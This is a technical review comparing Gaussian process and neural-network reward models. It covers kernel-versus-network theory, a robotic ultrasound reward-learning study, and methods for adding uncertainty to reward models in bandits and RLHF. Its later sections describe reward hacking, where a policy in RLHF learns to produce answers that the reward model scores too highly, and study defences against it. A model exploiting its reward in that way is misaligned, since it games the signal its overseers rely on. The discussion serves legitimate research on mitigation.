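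Later theorems quantify the gap between kernel methods and trained networks for targets that depend on one direction of the d-dimensional input, y = g(w·x). *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers kernels that treat all directions alike, as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels do. With between d² and d³ examples, such a kernel method learns at most the quadratic part of g. Gradient descent on a single unit with activation g learns the target from about d log d examples. For d = 1,000, that is about 7,000 examples, while a kernel method with 100 million would still miss any cubic part. However, the single unit has a large advantage because it is given the correct g in advance.

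Networks without that advantage can do nearly as well. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network can learn from about d examples when g is unknown, while kernel methods need dᵖ if g is a polynomial of degree p. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a standard network with one hidden layer and ordinary training can also learn from about d examples when the target depends on whether two inputs have the same sign.

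Some of the strongest guarantees need changes to the training procedure. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) gets its result by reusing training examples, which avoids a limit on methods that see each example only once. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends results of this kind to targets that depend on several directions. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), polynomial targets that depend on one direction can now be learned with the theoretical minimum number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. Harder choices of g can still need many more.

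These theorems mostly assume that inputs spread evenly in all directions, but images do not. Winther noted that kernels with fourth-order interactions did well at recognizing handwritten digits from 10,000 to 100,000 examples. If the number of examples needed is of order d⁴, the images behave as if they had about 10 dimensions instead of 400. Kernel methods are therefore at less of a disadvantage on such data than one would expect from the number of pixels.

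### Measured accuracy

Most direct comparisons of networks with their own kernels date from 2018 to 2020 and use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened image networks in the usual way and in the lazy regime:

| Network | Usual training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

These gaps exaggerate the weakness of kernels because the lazy networks had not finished fitting their training data, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images correctly. Arora, Du and colleagues avoided this problem in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) by computing the infinite-width kernel's predictions exactly. Their kernel's accuracy was only 6% below that of the matching finite network, though *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) still describes this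 difference in test performance as fairly large. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) compared many variants of both kinds of model to find out which design choices affect their accuracy.

Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width limit of a feature-learning network for learning the meanings of words from text and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, this limit did better than the kernel methods and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened. The kernel methods therefore did worse because of their fixed features rather than their infinite width. Lavie and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit.

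A network can outperform its GP in this way only because the two are not equivalent, so Neal's theorem cannot be the reason to prefer the network.

Kernels have often done better than trained networks on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) tested the NTK on 90 public datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples each. *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) cites that line of work as showing an advantage for such kernels, and also found one itself. On ten small non-image datasets, the NTK was much more accurate than five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer, and giving adjustable weights to the parts of the kernel added another 2 to 3 percentage points. A few hundred comparisons of hand-designed features are more like these datasets than like CIFAR-10, so a reward model that learns from them could become less accurate if a trained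 network replaced its kernel.

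## A Gaussian process reward model replaced by a network: robot ultrasound, 2020 to 2023

Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, aimed to teach a robot to find a good ultrasound view from demonstrations alone, without anyone scoring the images. They published the journal version in 2023 under a new title, *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking*. Both versions describe a GP reward model and a neural network substitute, but they justify the substitute differently.

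### Rewards from the order of the images

The robot's target was a blob of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 mm, which stood in for a tumour inside a soft container of ultrasound gel. A person guided the robot's arm by hand through ten searches, using the ultrasound monitor to find the blob. The recordings contain many poor images because the person had to look for the target, press through air pockets and find the right contact force.

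Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods, gives misleading results on such recordings. These methods, which include Levine and colleagues' GP model, assign high reward to whatever appears often in a demonstration, but most images from a long search don't show the target. Burke and colleagues assumed instead that people generally improve their view as they go. They drew 50,000 pairs of images, each pair from a single demonstration, and labelled the later image as better.

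Many of these labels are wrong. Suppose a demonstration has ten frames, and the target is visible in frames 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Of the 25 pairs with the target in only one frame, 22 have labels that rank that frame higher. If the model gives one reward to every frame with the target and another to every frame without it, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is log(22/3), or about 2.0. Frame 3 then gets the same high reward as frame 10, although three labels rank it below frames 4, 5 and 6, which don't show the target.

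This works only if the smoothness assumption makes the model treat frame 3 and frame 7 as similar. A model that can tell them apart by an incidental detail, such as the spread of the gel, can fit all the labels perfectly with a reward that rises steadily over time.

In the original model, that assumption comes from a GP over short image codes. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, reduces each 112-by-112-pixel image to 16 numbers and outputs a mean and a variance for each. The reward has a zero-mean GP prior over these codes with a Matérn-3/2 kernel, and the comparison likelihood is the sigmoid of the reward difference. The length-scale and noise levels also have priors, so the model is, strictly speaking, a mixture of GPs.

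Burke and colleagues chose a prior that they describe as favouring length-scales of about 1. The autoencoder's training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, under which two unrelated codes are typically 5.7 units apart. With a length-scale of 1, the rewards for codes that far apart have a correlation of only 0.0006, compared with 0.48 for codes one unit apart. A comparison therefore affects the rewards of similar images but has almost no effect on those of other images.

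They fitted the model by automatic differentiation variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for a close match to the posterior and computes the gradients automatically. They first tested the GP on a simulated grid with a hidden target, using five demonstrations in each of 100 layouts. When the demonstrations went straight to the target, an agent using the GP's mean reward earned an average return of 9.51, and one using the maximum entropy GP earned 9.58. When the demonstrator had to search first, the average was 7.42 with the GP's mean reward and 3.31 with the maximum entropy GP. The grid tests support the ranking assumption but don't test the neural substitute.

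### The substitute and its changing justification

The substitute model keeps the autoencoder and the comparison likelihood but replaces the GP with a fully connected network. Training produces a single reward function. It adjusts the encoder, decoder and reward network together to minimize the sum of the autoencoder's loss on both images and the comparison loss on the pair.

Burke and colleagues consider GP inference practical for a few demonstrations, especially with a sparse approximation. For larger datasets they propose the network, because it trains quickly and the comparisons can improve the image features as well as the reward. They acknowledge that the network does not provide the GP's uncertainty estimates.

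The early justification is that "single layer FCN's [fully connected networks] are known to approximate Gaussian processes". It doesn't mention width or random weights. The same passage presents the training as maximum likelihood inference under the probabilistic model, although maximum likelihood leaves out the GP prior.

The 2023 version states the approximation more carefully. Burke and colleagues now specify a "wide" network with independent, identically distributed Gaussian weights, and say that it approximates "a sample" from a GP as its width tends to infinity. They also call the substitute a deterministic approximation. Their claim about the limit is close to what Neal proved, and the phrase "a sample" reflects the fact that one network is a single function.

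But the corrected sentence describes a network before training. A sample from the prior contains no information about the demonstrations, so it can't serve as a reward. The GP that the network replaces has been conditioned on the comparisons, and the system uses its posterior mean. Even a sample from the posterior would be less accurate than that mean, with twice the expected squared error if the posterior describes the true reward correctly.

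### A network with no hidden layer

The architecture tables raise a more basic problem. They describe the reward predictor as one dense layer with a single output. The first version lists this layer as linear, and later versions give it a ReLU. With the 16-number code x as input, the reward is therefore

r(x) = w·x + b, or r(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

This function has 17 adjustable parameters and no hidden units, so Neal's theorem, which concerns the limit of infinitely many hidden units, does not apply.

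Before the ReLU, the output under Gaussian weights is exactly a GP, as for any linear model, but with a linear kernel instead of the Matérn kernel of the GP it replaces. The ReLU makes the output non-Gaussian, because at any given code the output is exactly zero for half of all random draws of the weights.

A linear reward cannot peak between two poor codes, with or without the ReLU. If the codes of good views lie between those of views with too little and too much contact force, this layer cannot rank the good views highest, but a Matérn GP can. The ReLU also creates a region where every reward is zero. When both images of a pair fall in that region, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the comparison has no effect on the weights.

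The encoder makes up for some of this. Its four convolutional layers and layer of 1,024 ReLU units still let the reward be a complicated function of the image, and training can move the good views to one side of the code space. But the theorem doesn't apply even when the encoder's layers are counted, because the 16-number code is a narrow layer. As the other layers widen, a random network of this shape approaches a deep GP. With Gaussian weights and no biases, the reward computed from the mean code would keep an excess kurtosis of 6/16 = 0.375 before the final ReLU, however wide the other layers became.

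The tables may omit a hidden layer, since the word "wide" makes little sense for a layer with one output. But two details suggest that there wasn't one. Elsewhere in the same paper, Burke and colleagues call the model a "single layer bottleneck reward network", and a separate table for simulated control tasks does list hidden layers, two of them with 32 units each, before a ReLU output. The code would settle the question. According to the 2023 paper, links to it are on a companion website, but the project page of Burke and colleagues summarizes the results without linking to the code.

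If the network had an unlisted wide layer of ReLU units, it would approximate a GP before training, but with a ReLU kernel instead of the Matérn kernel. The network listed for the control task has two layers of 32 units, which is narrow for approximating a GP. The earlier formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.0 before the output ReLU.

### The effect of training

The requirement of independent Gaussian weights is the easiest to satisfy. The tables don't specify the initial weights, but a wide hidden layer wouldn't need Gaussian ones. A layer with 16 inputs and no hidden units is exactly a GP only if its weights are Gaussian, but uniform weights would come close, giving an output with an excess kurtosis of −0.075 when all the code's entries are equal. After training starts, the weights are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same comparisons.

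The comparison loss is a bigger problem. Labels based on time order are always consistent within a demonstration, so they are separable whenever the codes allow a reward that rises from frame to frame. The reward gaps then keep growing as long as training continues. The autoencoder's loss limits the spread of the codes but does not penalize large reward weights. The one source of smoothing is that, during training, the reward network receives a random draw from the encoder's distribution for each image, which blurs small differences between frames.

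In the GP version, the autoencoder is trained first and its codes stay fixed, so the prior covariance between two images does not depend on the labels. In the jointly trained network, the comparisons change the encoder's codes. This is feature learning, so no kernel fixed in advance describes the result.

None of the conditions therefore supports the replacement as described, so the case for the network rests on its performance.

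### Agreement with human rankings

To test the reward models, Burke and colleagues took about 5,000 images from ten demonstrations and collected 5,000 human judgements of which of two images was better. They used a Bayesian model from their earlier work to turn these judgements into a ranking of all the images. They then measured each reward model's agreement with that ranking using Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, two rank correlations. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways.

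Most of the human ranking must come from the ranking model's assumptions, because the judgements contain too little information to determine it. Each image appears in two judgements on average. Specifying a complete ordering of 5,000 images takes about 54,000 bits, and 5,000 yes-or-no answers provide at most 5,000 bits. The temporal ranking GP is adapted from the same ranking model, so the test may slightly favour the GP.

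The results appear in a bar chart without printed values. Temporal ranking agreed strongly with the human ranking, and both maximum entropy models, one with a GP and one with a neural network, failed. A model that assumes the reward increases linearly over each demonstration did worse than temporal ranking, as did T-REX, which learns from a ranking of whole demonstrations. T-REX was at a disadvantage because Burke and colleagues had no quality scores for the demonstrations and ranked them by length.

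Several of the comparisons vary the temporal ranking model. In one, the network was trained without the autoencoder's reconstruction loss. It learned a reward that rose almost steadily with time and did about as well as the straight-line model. The encoder had found details that distinguish early frames from late ones, which is the failure one would expect from separable labels. Burke and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's benefit to its regularizing effect.

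Training the autoencoder first and then fitting either the GP or the single-layer network to its codes proved, in their words, "an extremely effective strategy". This is the comparison that bears most directly on the replacement:

| Comparison | What differs | Does it isolate GP against network? |
|---|---|---|
| GP and network on the same pretrained codes | The reward function, its prior and the fitting method | Yes, though not which of the three matters |
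| GP on pretrained codes, network trained with its encoder | The codes as well | No |
| Network with and without the autoencoder's loss | The codes | No |
| Temporal ranking and maximum entropy | How demonstrations are turned into rewards | No |

The good result on shared codes is evidence that the network can replace the GP for ranking these images, but not that the two models are equivalent. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the rewards, so scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree perfectly with scores of 1, 20 and 300. A linear reward will also rank images well if the autoencoder places good and bad views at opposite ends of some direction.

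The result also weakens part of the case for the network. If pretrained codes work this well, training the encoder together with the reward was not essential here. The paper also does not give running times. By the earlier estimates, a GP, especially a sparse one, can handle 5,000 images, so the network's speed would matter more with hundreds of thousands.

### Control tasks

The 2023 paper adds a test on five simulated control problems, in which the network learned a reward from 100 expert demonstrations and a new agent then trained on that reward. GAIL and AIRL are established methods for imitating demonstrations. The figures are average returns for the best of three runs, and higher is better.

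| Task | Expert | Ranking network | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −150 | −189 | −315 | −948 |
| Acrobot | −74 | −82 | −293 | −78 |
| Hopper | 3,437 | 183 | 3,416 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,194 | 131 | 1,220 | 1,000 |
| Ant | 801 | −1,559 | 886 | −15 |

The ranking network did well on the first two tasks, where the agent has to reach a goal and later states are better, though AIRL did slightly better on Acrobot. In the other three tasks the agent has to keep moving, so later states are no better than earlier ones, and the learned reward was nearly useless. Burke and colleagues attribute these failures to the ranking assumption. They didn't test a GP on any of these tasks, so we can't tell from the table whether the network performed worse than a GP would have.

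### The robot trials and a second Gaussian process

Burke and colleagues ran 15 trials on the robot with temporal ranking and 15 with the maximum entropy GP, using the same pretrained codes and search method for both. Each trial lasted about five minutes and ended when the probe settled or after 350 frames. They scored each trial's final image with the model they had fitted to the human judgements. Temporal ranking averaged 0.254 (standard deviation 0.079) and the maximum entropy method averaged 0.119 (standard deviation 0.198), a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Temporal ranking consistently found the target, while the maximum entropy method often missed it or showed only a small part of it.

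These trials are good evidence for learning from the order of the images, but they don't compare the GP reward with the network reward, and Burke and colleagues don't specify which one the ranking trials used.

The search itself relied on another GP, one that models the reward as a function of the probe's position in three dimensions. It has a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of at most 1 cm, and it starts each trial with no data. At every step the robot takes an image, the reward model scores it, and the position GP treats the score as a noisy measurement. The robot then moves to the position with the highest value of

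μ + βσ, with β = 1

where μ and σ are the position GP's mean and standard deviation. The 2020 versions print a minus sign, which would keep the robot away from places it hasn't visited, so the plus sign in 2023 is presumably a correction.

The robot could therefore explore even with a neural reward model. But σ measures uncertainty about positions the probe has not visited, not about whether the reward model has scored an image correctly. The position GP assumes the same noise variance, 0.5, for every score. With a prior variance of 1, a single score of y moves the mean at that position to 0.67y, whether the image resembles the demonstrations or shows an air pocket unlike anything in them. A GP reward model could supply a variance for each image. If that variance were 2 for an unfamiliar image, adding it to the noise variance would reduce the mean to 0.29y. Burke and colleagues mention risk-averse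 policies as a use for the reward's uncertainty but report no experiment that uses it, so a network with the same mean as the GP would have performed equally well in their tests.

The search also depends on the scale of the rewards, which rank correlations do not measure. Suppose the robot has visited one position and is choosing between staying there and going somewhere far away, where μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the visit gave a reward of 0.5, staying is worth 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 and going far away is worth 1, so the robot explores. If every reward were twice as large, staying would be worth 1.24 and the robot would stay. Training the network for longer can enlarge its rewards in this way without changing how it ranks the images.

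### The follow-up study

The early justification persisted after it was corrected. In *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (2023), which Burke co-authored, Jiang, Bi and colleagues explain their use of a fully connected network by saying that such a network "is often used to approximate the Gaussian processes". They cite Neal but don't mention the width, the random weights or the word "sample".

Jiang and colleagues' model changes the labels more than the network. Temporal ranking compares images only within a demonstration and tends to give its highest reward to the last frame, even if the demonstration ended at a poor view. Jiang and colleagues instead rank images by how close the probe was to its final pose, which lets them compare images from different demonstrations. They also discard demonstrations that end far from the others. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the difference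 between any two. They multiply this difference by 10 before applying the sigmoid, so the model can still predict a preference with a probability of up to 0.99995.

This system has no GP. Jiang and colleagues consider GP path planning impractical on patients because it needs too much contact and time. Their robot makes one sweep over the target and builds a three-dimensional volume from it. A network then scores thousands of simulated images cut from that volume, and the robot moves to the pose with the best score. Picking the highest of so many scores favours images that the network scored too highly, and the network gives no error bars to flag them. To guard against inaccurate predictions, Jiang and colleagues average the rewards of neighbouring poses before choosing the best. This helps with isolated errors but not with a whole region that the network scores too highly.

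## How neural reward models regain uncertainty, 2020 to 2026

Training a single network on comparisons gives a reward function without uncertainty estimates. Researchers have found several ways to add them. Some methods use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so their guarantees hold only for extremely wide networks. Others work at any width and do not rely on Neal's theorem, for example by putting a probability distribution on only the last layer's weights.

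### Confidence bounds from gradients

The strongest case for replacing a GP with a trained network comes from bandit problems. In a contextual bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of K options and receives a noisy reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. To keep regret low, the algorithm has to try options whose reward is uncertain, so it needs error bars on its reward estimates.

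Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, introduced NeuralUCB, which trains a network f on the rewards seen so far and picks the option with the highest value of

f(x) + γ √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x)/H), with Z = λI + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ/H

Here g(x) is the list of derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights, H is the width, and the sum runs over the options chosen so far. The number λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, and γ controls how much the algorithm explores.

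By a standard matrix identity, the square root equals 1/√λ times the posterior standard deviation of a GP with kernel g(x)·g(x′)/H and noise variance λ. In a wide network, that kernel is the NTK. In the earlier example of two inputs 60 degrees apart, with one observation y = 1 at x and λ = 1, the predictions are 0.5 at x and 0.24 at t, with standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.94. With γ = 1, the algorithm chooses x again because x scores 1.21 and t scores 1.18. With γ = 2, it chooses t, which scores 2.12 compared with 1.91 for x.

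Zhou and colleagues proved that with a wide enough network, regret over T rounds grows as √T times a measure of the NTK's complexity, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that the network stays close to its linearization, which in effect supports both claim (b), matching predictions, and claim (c), matching uncertainty, for a GP with the NTK as its kernel.

With λ = 1, one step of the proof requires the network's width H to be at least a constant times T⁷, where T is the number of rounds, with further factors for depth. For 10,000 rounds, T⁷ is 10²⁸. Zhou and colleagues used 20 hidden units in synthetic experiments with 10,000 rounds, and 100 on real datasets with 15,000 rounds. They note that the theoretical requirement is probably not tight, and that their networks are smaller than it suggests.

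The experiments depart from the theory in other ways too. On handwritten digits the network had 784,100 weights, so the matrix Z would have taken about 4.9 terabytes. Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal, so the error bar no longer exactly matches the GP's. They also tuned γ by trial instead of using the theorem's formula. NeuralUCB had lower regret than a version with fixed NTK features, so at least part of its success came from learning features, which the guarantee does not cover.

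Even when the network is wide enough, NeuralUCB's regret bound can be uninformative. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that for some reward functions, the bound is at least √(K/2) × T. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no algorithm's regret can exceed T anyway. NeuralUCB may still perform well in these cases, since only the bound is weak. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), Kassraie and Krause solved the problem with a tighter bound for a modified algorithm, though the analysis still relies on the NTK.

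### Bandits that learn from comparisons

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to comparison data. In each round, the algorithm shows a person two options. The first has the highest predicted reward, and the second has the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty about how its reward differs from the first option's. The network trains on the comparison loss plus a weight penalty that keeps the reward gaps finite.

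The error bar for a lead is computed from the difference between the two options' gradients. It equals the posterior standard deviation of the lead under a GP with the NTK when each comparison is treated as a measurement of the lead with noise variance λ/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible leads. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest lead is 2 and κ is 0.105, so λ = 1 gives a noise variance of 9.5. In the two-input example, the lead of x over t has a prior standard deviation of 1.03. One comparison reduces it to 0.98, and a hundred reduce it to 0.30, regardless of which input is preferred.

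Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every predicted lead is at most

γ × (standard deviation of the lead) + 2ε

where ε is an error due to finite width. A bound on differences is what a reward model needs, and Verma and colleagues point out that it applies to reward models for language models.

But ε grows as the number of comparisons to the power 4/3 and shrinks only as H^(−1/6), where H is the number of hidden units, ignoring logarithms. Keeping ε the same when the number of comparisons doubles therefore requires 256 times as many hidden units. With 1,000 comparisons, the comparison factor is 10,000, and offsetting it requires about 10²⁴ hidden units.

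The multiplier γ is also large, at least 7.9 when λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. True leads never exceed 2, so when the predicted lead is zero, the bound adds no information unless the standard deviation is below about 0.25. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues set γ to 1 and used two hidden layers of 50 units. Their algorithms had lower regret than ones that assume a linear reward, but the experiments did not include a GP.

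They prefer a network to a GP because GPs have "limited expressive power". But their proof requires the network to behave like a linear model whose features are its gradients at initialization, and that model is a GP with the NTK. The network can be more expressive than this GP only if it learns features, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

If the NTK describes a network well, one can also skip the training and use the kernel in a GP. This gives the exact posterior when the noise is Gaussian, though computing time grows, as usual for GPs, with the cube of the number of data points. An early test in reinforcement learning used the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. GPs with the NNGP kernel or the NTK did at least as well as GPs with the squared exponential kernel. This is encouraging, but the task has only two state variables,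 so the result is little evidence of how these kernels would perform on images or text.

### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer

Most reward networks end in a linear layer, so the reward is r(x) = θ·h(x), where h(x) is the list of features computed by the earlier layers. The **last-layer Laplace approximation** adds error bars to such a network in four steps:

1. Train the network, then hold the features h(x) fixed.
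2. Give the final weights θ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and find their most probable value θ* given the comparisons.
3. Compute the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss at θ*, which is P = λI + Σ w d dᵀ. The sum runs over comparisons, d is the winner's features minus the loser's, and w is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted lead.
4. Approximate the posterior over θ by a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance S = P⁻¹.

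Like any linear model with Gaussian weights, the reward is then a GP, with

mean = θ*·h(x)

kernel = h(x)ᵀ S h(x′)

This holds at any width and does not depend on the central limit theorem. It also gives the covariance between two rewards, which GP-based rules for choosing questions require.

Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. Item A has features (1, 0), item B has (0, 1), and a judge prefers A. The most probable weights are then 0.34 and −0.34. The standard deviation of the difference between their rewards drops from 1.41 to 1.18. A's reward is 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

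The method treats the features as certain, even though they were learned from the same data. For example, an unfamiliar item that hardly activates the features, with h = (0.1, 0), gets a reward of 0.03 with a standard deviation of only 0.09. That is far lower than the standard deviation for A, which a judge has seen. In the ultrasound study, if the encoder gave an image of an air pocket the same features as a good view, both images would get the same reward and the same error bar.

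The number of features also limits how much uncertainty the model can represent. With 512 features, 512 exact and independent measurements would determine the reward at every input, even those far from the data. A GP with a Matérn kernel would still have nearly its full prior variance there. Adding uncertainty about the earlier layers would help but would require much more memory.

### Choosing questions for a language model

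*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applied the last-layer method to a small language model, Pythia-70M. The final layer has about 512 weights, so the matrix P takes about 2 megabytes. Training also changed roughly 6 million weights in the last two layers of the model. A matrix for all these weights would take about 290 terabytes, so the method leaves out uncertainty about nearly all the weights that training changed.

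Bayesian RLHF uses the posterior to choose which pairs of answers to compare. It draws a reward function from the posterior and takes the answer with the highest sampled reward. It then picks a second answer, either a strong one or one whose chance of losing is very uncertain. A setting α mixes these two rules, and α = 1 uses only the first. Another reward model judged the pairs in place of a human.

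| Training comparisons | Bayesian RLHF, best α | Random pairs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 59.7% (α = 0.5) | 56.1% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 63.5% (α = 1) | 54.9% | 1 |

The figures are accuracies on comparisons left out of training. Every value of α did better than random pairs, which is fairly good evidence that choosing questions helps. But Cercola and colleagues report the best of five settings, and the baseline became less accurate with more data, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. In the larger experiment, the rule that selects the most uncertain rival had the lowest accuracy of the five settings, 58.7%. Cercola and colleagues also did not test the same selection rules without a posterior, so the gain may not come from the uncertainty estimates.

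Cercola and colleagues tested their method against a Matérn GP on finding the minimum of a standard test function from pairwise comparisons. With two variables, their method's final error was 44% lower on average. With ten variables, the GP ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed 4,000. The kernel matrix would take only about 14 megabytes even if all 1,300 items were distinct, so something else in the implementation must have filled the memory, and the failure is weak evidence about GPs in general.

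### Comparing methods on larger models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of adding uncertainty to language-model rewards:

- **Ensemble of heads.** Twenty small networks, each with two layers of 128 units, score the same fixed features.
- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of small trainable additions change the layers of the language model itself.
- **Dropout.** The model switches off random features 20 times and measures how much an implicit reward varies.
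- **Bayesian linear head.** This is the last-layer Laplace approximation with a simplified matrix P.

The simplification replaces each slope w with 1 so that updating the matrix takes little computation. The slope of the sigmoid is never above 0.25, so every comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. In the two-feature example, this reduces the standard deviation of the lead from 1.18 to 0.82. The study also uses an interval of only half a standard deviation on each side of the reward, compared with two standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. The Bayesian head's intervals are therefore much narrower than ordinary 95% posterior intervals.

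The researchers trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

Their main score counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. If a is the accuracy, C the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and W the share on which it is confident and wrong, the score is

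C/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W/((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model with 80% accuracy, C = 0.5 and W = 0.05 scores 0.46.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use fixed features improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. With general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. This is consistent with the weakness of the last-layer method, whose error bars are reliable only if its features are good.

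The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate, usually differing from the observed frequencies by no more than 0.10 on average. The bounds on those probabilities usually had an average error below 0.04, but this measure is lenient. It counts only lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have no error.

Checking whether two intervals overlap also discards the covariance between the rewards. In the two-feature example, the standard deviations of A and B sum to 1.84, while the standard deviation of the lead is 1.18. Two answers to the same prompt often share many features, so the gap between these figures can be much larger in practice. *RewardUQ* therefore does not test the joint posterior, one of the main benefits of a last-layer GP. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where errors in the reward do the most damage.

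### Uncertainty during policy training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained, called the policy, produces answers and a reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Error bars on the scores could help if they are used to lower the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain.

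Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large that reduction should be. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. They imagine an adversary who may replace the reward distribution with a worse one but pays a similar penalty for changing it. The resulting reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

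where E averages over the reward model's distribution for r. For a Gaussian, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose answer 1 has mean reward 2 and standard deviation 1, and answer 2 has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3. With β = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1.00 and 1.41, so the policy should prefer answer 2, whose reward is less uncertain. With β = 5, they are 1.90 and 1.49, so it should prefer answer 1.

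The same formula covers three earlier rules for ensembles. It approaches the average of the members' rewards as β grows and the lowest reward as β shrinks. The Gaussian version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which other researchers had already tried with a multiplier chosen by experiment.

The Gaussian version can be badly wrong when members disagree sharply. If eight members score an answer at 2 and two score it at −1, then with β = 0.2 the exact formula gives −0.68. The Gaussian version gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. They stress that the formula helps only if the variances are accurate. Their paper contains no experiments. A small β can make the penalty extreme. At β = 0.01 it is 50 times the variance, and they allow a separate constant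 to soften it.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage*, avoid estimating a posterior. Their starting point is a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change in the final weights that would move it to the other side of the average:

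Δ = |r − r̄| / ‖h − h̄‖

where r̄ and h̄ are the group's average reward and features. They multiply the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, so easily reversed judgements count for less, or even count in the opposite direction.

This is closely related to the last-layer posterior. If the final weights had independent Gaussian errors of variance 1, Δ would be the number of standard deviations between the answer's reward and the group's average. The method therefore doesn't need the reward model's training data, but it doesn't account for which directions in feature space the comparisons have already determined. A rival method, AdvPO, uses a matrix computed from that data.

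Ono and colleagues let a stronger reward model judge the results. The table gives the percentage of answers it preferred to a human-written one, for a summarization task and for general instructions:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble of three, with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
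| BSPO, which changes reward training | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Ono and colleagues' method | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

Their method had the highest score in five of six settings, including three not shown here. The ensemble penalty did worse than standard training in all four summarization settings, so adding an uncertainty estimate doesn't necessarily reduce reward hacking. The ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones did not improve its result on summaries with Pythia 1B. The same judge was used to tune and score every method, so the absolute scores are probably too high.

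In the same study, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point under standard training. With the new method, it stayed around 60%. Ono and colleagues also tested whether changes to the last layer can approximate the effect of changes to the whole reward model. The rank correlation between Δ and an answer's robustness to random changes in all the weights was 0.72, so the last layer captures much of the model's sensitivity, at least for this network and task.

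Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict quantiles of numerical ratings, without using a GP or a distribution over weights. They then use held-out ratings to decide how many neighbouring quantile ranges an interval must include. With 999 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, they choose the smallest number of ranges that covers at least 900 of the ratings. This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for new data that resemble the held-out set, whatever the network's width.

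In each test, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the examples with the smallest uncertainty and measured the share of variance in the ratings that the model explained:

| Dataset | Quantile method | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
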